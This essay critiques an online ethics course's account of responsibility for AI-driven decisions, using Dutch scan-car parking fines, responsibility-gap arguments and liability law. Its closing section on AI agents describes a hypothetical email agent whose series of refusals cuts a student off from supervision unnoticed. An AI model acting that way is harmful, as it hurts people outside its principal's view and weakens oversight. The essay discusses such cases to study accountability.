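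Nobody at city hall looked at this car, but the city chose to use scan cars, hired the contractor and has the error statistics. Its officials know that some of the year's fines will be wrong, though not which ones. It makes more sense to hold them responsible for how many errors get through, and for how easily drivers can get them corrected, than for the dent. Sometimes a municipality is more directly involved in the error. One driver in the national study reported a new plate, but the municipality failed to record the change properly, and the driver got nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (2026), a briefing note from the interior ministry, treats scan cars as a local matter on which the cabinet should not pass judgement.

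The inspector meets the course's conditions most easily. He is a competent adult, he looked at the photograph, and he could have said no. Whether he could have spotted the error depends on what else was on his screen. One supplier told the data protection authority that it shows inspectors the colour and make of the registered car. If the screen shows that the registered car is a red Fiat and the photograph shows a blue Volvo, the inspector should notice. Without that information, he has only a dented digit to check against the software's reading. The software is nearly always right, and people who work with such software tend to stop checking it carefully, which is called automation bias.

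He has even less chance when the database contains an error. If a driver's payment reaches the register late, the photograph looks the same as if she hadn't paid. Some parking companies run a second check at night to catch these cases, but an inspector can't introduce one.

The course is therefore too quick to let the inspector take responsibility. He made the final decision, but other people had already determined how likely he was to get it right.

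### Is it worse to act than to omit?

The course teaches that people are responsible for omissions as well as acts, but that omissions are less bad. On this view, for example, killing someone is worse than letting them die. The course presents this difference as settled, although philosophers have argued about it for decades.

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) tests the claim with two cases that differ in only one respect. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the head back under, but he doesn't need to, and the child drowns while he watches.

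If letting someone die were less bad in itself, Jones could offer that as a partial defence. Rachels thinks it would be no defence, and concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance. He argues that most real killings seem worse because of other factors. The killers we read about often act for gain, while the people we hear of letting someone die are mostly doctors acting out of kindness.

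Defenders of the distinction can reply that one pair of cases doesn't establish a general principle. The blog post *Killing and Letting Die* (5election, 2012) makes this point and adds that many people see a moral difference between active and passive euthanasia. Jones is also so wicked that his motive may hide a difference that matters in other cases. The difference is easier to see in a case without a villain. Most people think that you may keep your life savings even if giving them away would save a stranger, but that you may not kill a stranger to keep them.

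One explanation is that a person's body belongs to her, and it wouldn't really be hers if others could harm it whenever that did more good overall. This supports some limits on how people treat each other, but it doesn't by itself show why the limits should be stricter for doing harm than for allowing it. In a companion article, *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels took the opposing side seriously enough to recommend a defence of it, Richard Trammell's "Saving Life and Taking Life".

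The savings example suggests that the distinction matters in some cases. But the course's claim allows no exceptions, and Jones's case looks like one.

Chapter 3's claim about omissions also fits badly with chapter 2, which explains only one moral theory, utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* says that consequentialists believe doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and that almost all their opponents disagree. Most utilitarians therefore don't think the distinction matters in itself, though they can accept that acts often have worse effects than omissions. A learner whom chapter 2 persuaded of utilitarianism has good reason to reject chapter 3's claim.

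The distinction gives odd results for parking tickets too. Suppose officials learn that the software misreads a certain type of plate but put off the repair, and 500 drivers get wrong fines. The inspector acted each time he confirmed a fine, while the officials only failed to fix the fault. Yet the officials are more to blame, because they knew about the fault and he didn't. Rachels points out that people can judge a decision to let something happen as they would judge any other decision, and the decision to delay the repair was a bad one. This fits the course's view that people are responsible for what they deliberately and knowingly choose to omit. That wording doesn't cover officials who never looked for the fault.

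### Responsibility without blame

The course explains moral responsibility only through blame and leaves out praise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who rescues a drowning person deserves praise, while someone who refuses to help may deserve blame. An inspector who notices the dented plate and stops the fine is also responsible for that decision, and a city that looks only for people to blame will learn little from inspectors who catch errors.

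Responsibility can also concern the future. Before anything goes wrong, someone can have the job of testing the software on damaged plates or of investigating complaints. The data protection authority recommends that municipalities agree clearly with their contractors on who is responsible for what and look for gaps, which is useful even if it never identifies a culprit.

The course's word "answerable" covers more than blame. Slides from the University of Edinburgh, which use the same Amsterdam case, describe accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain, the forum can ask questions, and the actor may face consequences. But drivers can't ask good questions without information. When the data protection authority collected its answers in January 2025, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car on the fine, and seven still required drivers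 to pay while an objection was pending.

The owner fined because of someone else's dented plate may never learn whether anyone deserved blame. She can still expect the city to explain what happened, cancel the fine and check whether other damaged plates cause the same error.

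## Does the course's account leave cases in which nobody is to blame?

Amsterdam's human inspector takes responsibility for parking fines, and the first page of chapter 3 of the Ethics of AI MOOC ends with the question of who will do so if algorithms one day replace the inspector too. The next three pages of the chapter don't contain an answer.

The course's view that organisations can be morally responsible suggests that the city is responsible with or without an inspector, but this is only a partial answer. A driver could still get a wrong fine even if the city bought a well-tested system, watched its error rate and fixed every fault it found. In that case, it isn't obvious that anyone did anything wrong. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Chapter 3 describes the problem but doesn't use the term.

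### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and begins with ordinary objects. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles work and you controlled this one. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions aren't part of normal use. Operating instructions, whether written or understood, transfer both control and responsibility from the maker to the user.

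Learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings its maker never saw.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
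4. So neither can fairly be held responsible for what it does.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the lift's performance will approach the best possible, but a machine that learns this way has to make some errors, and nobody could have predicted this one.

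The argument fits a plate reader less well than the lift, because a city can test a fixed version of the software and use only that version. Matthias's more general worry still applies, since nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network which dented plates it will misread.

Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from unpredictable cases to no responsibility. In a footnote, he concedes that makers can predict errors statistically, but he dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee against an error. Yet we often blame people for taking statistical risks. We blame a drunk driver, for example, even though she doesn't know whom she will hit, or whether she will hit anyone. Amsterdam's officials can't predict individual errors, but they know from their own statistics that errors will happen. That knowledge is enough to make them responsible for a decision to send out fines that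 nobody has checked. Matthias's argument works only where the risk was reasonable.

### Many hands and the human in the loop

The Ethics of AI MOOC gives two reasons for thinking that responsibility is hard to assign, both different from Matthias's. The first, on the chapter's fourth page, is that people and machines increasingly make decisions together, as "cognitive hybrids". A public body's decisions can involve so many people and algorithms that it is hard to guarantee the safeguard many people think is enough, a human in the loop who can monitor the system or step in at some point.

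Even a person in a position to check a machine may not prevent a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains didn't dispute the Vincennes' identification because they assumed its more sophisticated defence system had given its crew information that they themselves lacked. Matthias has a more basic objection to relying on human checks. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. The system would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

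The course's first reason shows only that culprits may be hard to find, not that there are none. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, separate the responsibility gap from the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm. Their example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to work out who was responsible for what.

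Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think there can also be nobody to blame when many people contribute to a harm (the problem of "many hands"), because each person may have a good excuse. This problem existed in bureaucracies long before machine learning.

Suppose a parking company sends its payment records to the national register once an hour. That does little harm while someone checks for payments that haven't reached the register yet. Then the city drops the check because the scanner hardly ever misreads a plate, and drivers who have just paid start getting fines. The company and the city each had a sensible reason, but somebody should have asked how the two decisions would interact. If that was nobody's job, the people who divided up the work are at fault. The course mentions governance structures without developing the point,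 and this case would be a good way to develop it.

### Does a seat-belt alarm coerce the driver?

The second reason is persuasive technology, which influences what people do. Many cars beep until the driver fastens the seat belt, and the course calls this a kind of coercion. It teaches that an action is voluntary only if the person acts intentionally and free from controlling influences. If a machine controls someone's choice, that person may not be fully responsible for it.

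The beep probably isn't coercion. According to Smids, in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, coercive technology works by direct force or a credible threat. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, uses a stricter definition, which requires that the person have no choice. A driver can ignore the beep and put up with the noise. The beep isn't manipulation either, because manipulation works through hidden influence and the alarm is meant to be heard.

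Most drivers who don't wear a seat belt don't need to be forced to. Swedish research summarised in Trafikverket's *Seat Belt Reminders* found that most of them favoured seat belts, and had often forgotten or were only making a short trip. Only 2.5% were opposed. The beep reminds forgetful drivers to do what they already wanted to do, but it pressures the few who object, and a loud enough alarm might burden their choice too much to count as persuasion on Jacobs's definition.

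The United States tried something much closer to coercion in the mid-1970s. *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (Brey, 2006) describes a federal law requiring cars that wouldn't start until the people in them had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it. Many had the mechanism illegally removed, others fastened the belt and stuffed it under the seat, and the government soon repealed the law.

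Even under real coercion, somebody would be to blame, because some of the responsibility would pass to whoever did the coercing. Responsibility also shifts if an inspector can confirm a fine on his screen with one click but has to write a paragraph to cancel it. He is less to blame for the wrong fines he confirms, and whoever designed or ordered the screen is more to blame. Brey sensibly recommends that makers and users settle who is responsible before they start using such technology.

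The course's other examples, dating sites and music services that choose what people see and hear, are better than the seat belt. Users of a dating site can't tell whose pictures it left out, so they don't know what to object to.

### What people should have known

The Ethics of AI MOOC also creates its own gap by limiting responsibility to what people "deliberately and knowingly" choose to do or omit. Suppose a supplier never tested its scanner on damaged plates. The rule holds the engineers responsible if they discussed the test and skipped it to save money, but not if the test never occurred to anyone. This excuses the more careless supplier and gives companies a reason not to look for faults. The gap doesn't depend on learning machines, since the rule would equally excuse a mechanic who never thought to check the brakes on an ordinary lift.

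The usual reply is that people can be blamed for what they should have known. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver who runs a red light, not knowing that this is forbidden, and causes an accident. She is still responsible, because anyone who drives has a duty to know the rules.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) contrasts two philosophers' views on when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman thinks it is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be to blame without ever having been aware of acting wrongly, if their ignorance comes from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. On Zimmerman's view, an engineer who never learned about dented plates is to blame if she skipped a safety course she knew she ought to take, but if she was merely thoughtless, she is to blame only on Sher's view.

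Adopting Zimmerman's view would change the course less, because on his view all blame still comes from a knowing choice. But Sher's view is closer to how we treat professionals. People who sell plate readers are expected to think about damaged plates as part of their job, so we would still blame a supplier who never did if a driver were wrongly fined as a result.

What people should have known also depends on when they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a computer worm as an experiment when worms were new. The worm copied itself much faster than he expected. It was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. Similarly, the first city to use scan cars had a better excuse for missing a problem than a city that starts using them now.

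Lauwaert and Oimann also use foresight to argue against Matthias's claim that responsibility requires control. In their example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control at that moment, but they hold her responsible because she knew the risk when she got in. By the same reasoning, they say, the most obvious culprit when a self-driving car hits someone is the person who chose to use it.

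This goes too far, because everyone who drives takes a risk. If the self-driving car crashes less often than its owner would, she has made the roads safer by letting it drive, and blaming her when it does crash seems harsh. The driver with epilepsy is to blame only if her risk was unreasonable, which depends on how likely a seizure was. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap can remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. A gap can also remain when people foresaw a small risk and were right to take it.

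### Who answers when nobody is at fault?

Some philosophers think the remaining cases are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same from AI if the technology reduces overall risk, the risk to each individual is as small as possible, and the failure rate is as low as is technically feasible.

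Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody yet knows what reasonable precautions are for AI, so the comparison with bridges is circular. The objection is serious for weapons but less so for parking, where a city can count its errors and refund the fines. The condition about individuals still matters for parking, because a low average error rate would not have helped the driver who got nine wrong fines.

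Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are at least four responsibility gaps, and only one concerns blame. The parking examples here are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | In a city without inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | The scanner misreads a plate in a way no sensible test would have caught |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | The employee who answers the phone can't say why the driver got a fine |
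| Public accountability | A public body that explains itself to citizens | The council asks how the software works, and the supplier calls it a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers think wrong fines are the city's problem |

Only the first of these gaps might be unavoidable. The city could close the others by training its staff, writing better contracts and giving someone the job of reducing errors, even if nobody deserves blame for any particular fine.

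Goetze deals with what people owe each other when nobody is to blame. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. They didn't pour the gravy, but they had so much influence on the child that it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Goetze calls this "moral entanglement" and thinks developers are similarly entangled with their systems, because they choose the training data and decide when training is finished. When a system causes harm, they should apologise, explain what happened and help put it right, even if they aren't to blame.

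This gives the driver something that a verdict of "nobody's fault" doesn't. But Goetze also says that the obligation is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is doubtful. It would mean that an engineer whose work is central to her identity owes the driver more than a colleague who only wants the salary, even though they wrote the same code.

The course could adopt the four gaps most easily, because its definition of accountability is already broad enough to include them. To accept Goetze's view, it would have to stop tying moral responsibility to blame alone. It could blame the careless supplier only if it replaced "knowingly" with something like "knew or should have known". Simpson and Müller's view requires no change to the course's definitions, but it does require a standard of reasonable care, which these course pages don't provide.

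### AI agents

When the course opened in 2020, the usual example was a system that produced one result at a time, such as a suggested fine, for a person to accept or reject. AI agents plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, and often there is no single decision for anyone to check.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. If she approves every action, she might as well do the work herself. If she only reviews the overall pattern, she may discover too late that the agent has cut a student off from supervision through a series of refusals, none of which would have looked worth stopping on its own.

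They propose doing much of the oversight before the agent acts. The group leader writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Afterwards she reads the records and improves the instructions. If she does this carelessly, she can be blamed in the ordinary way. If the agent doesn't follow good instructions, the company that provided it is accountable.

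If the group leader did everything right and the student still suffered, she owes the student an explanation but doesn't deserve blame. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability" because, like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. This reply is convincing for a leaked manuscript, which any group leader should guard against, but less convincing for a type of harm nobody had imagined.

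The idea also exposes a weakness in Matthias's argument. Matthias says that calling someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain herself when asked or that she deserves reactions such as resentment. If she lacked control, resentment may be unfair, but others can still ask her to explain herself.

Baum and colleagues don't cover organisations that supervise agents, or groups of agents that interact. A city without inspectors could soon involve both. The city's agent might ask a parking company's agent whether a driver has paid, get a wrong answer and send a fine. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that nobody may be culpable for harms that arise from such combinations, and that systems should record what each part contributed. Those records would make mistakes much easier to trace, but nobody would be to blame for a decision just because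 the records showed that it contributed to the harm, if the decision was reasonable.

Other recent work finds similar problems. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs responsibility can't be clearly attributed or enforced, and leaves open whether it should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered its action or the organisation that deployed it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because nobody has complete control over the agent. But responsibility doesn't require complete control. We blame owners for letting a dangerous dog off the lead, even though they can't completely control the dog.

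An AI agent that nobody seems to own is a harder case for the course. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or an associated entity, such as its owner "if one can be found". The course rules out holding the AI accountable and relies on the organisations behind the system, which doesn't help a victim who can't identify them.

The course also sets legal responsibility aside, and EU law has since changed. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made fault-based claims easier for victims to bring, but the EU withdrew it in October 2025, according to lecture slides from HPI (2026), a German computing institute. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* still discussed it as current in May 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, but only if the product is defective, so harm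 that emerges without a defect could fall outside it. A Dutch driver with a wrong parking fine can ask the municipality for her money back without relying on either directive, because the municipality is legally responsible whether or not an inspector was involved.
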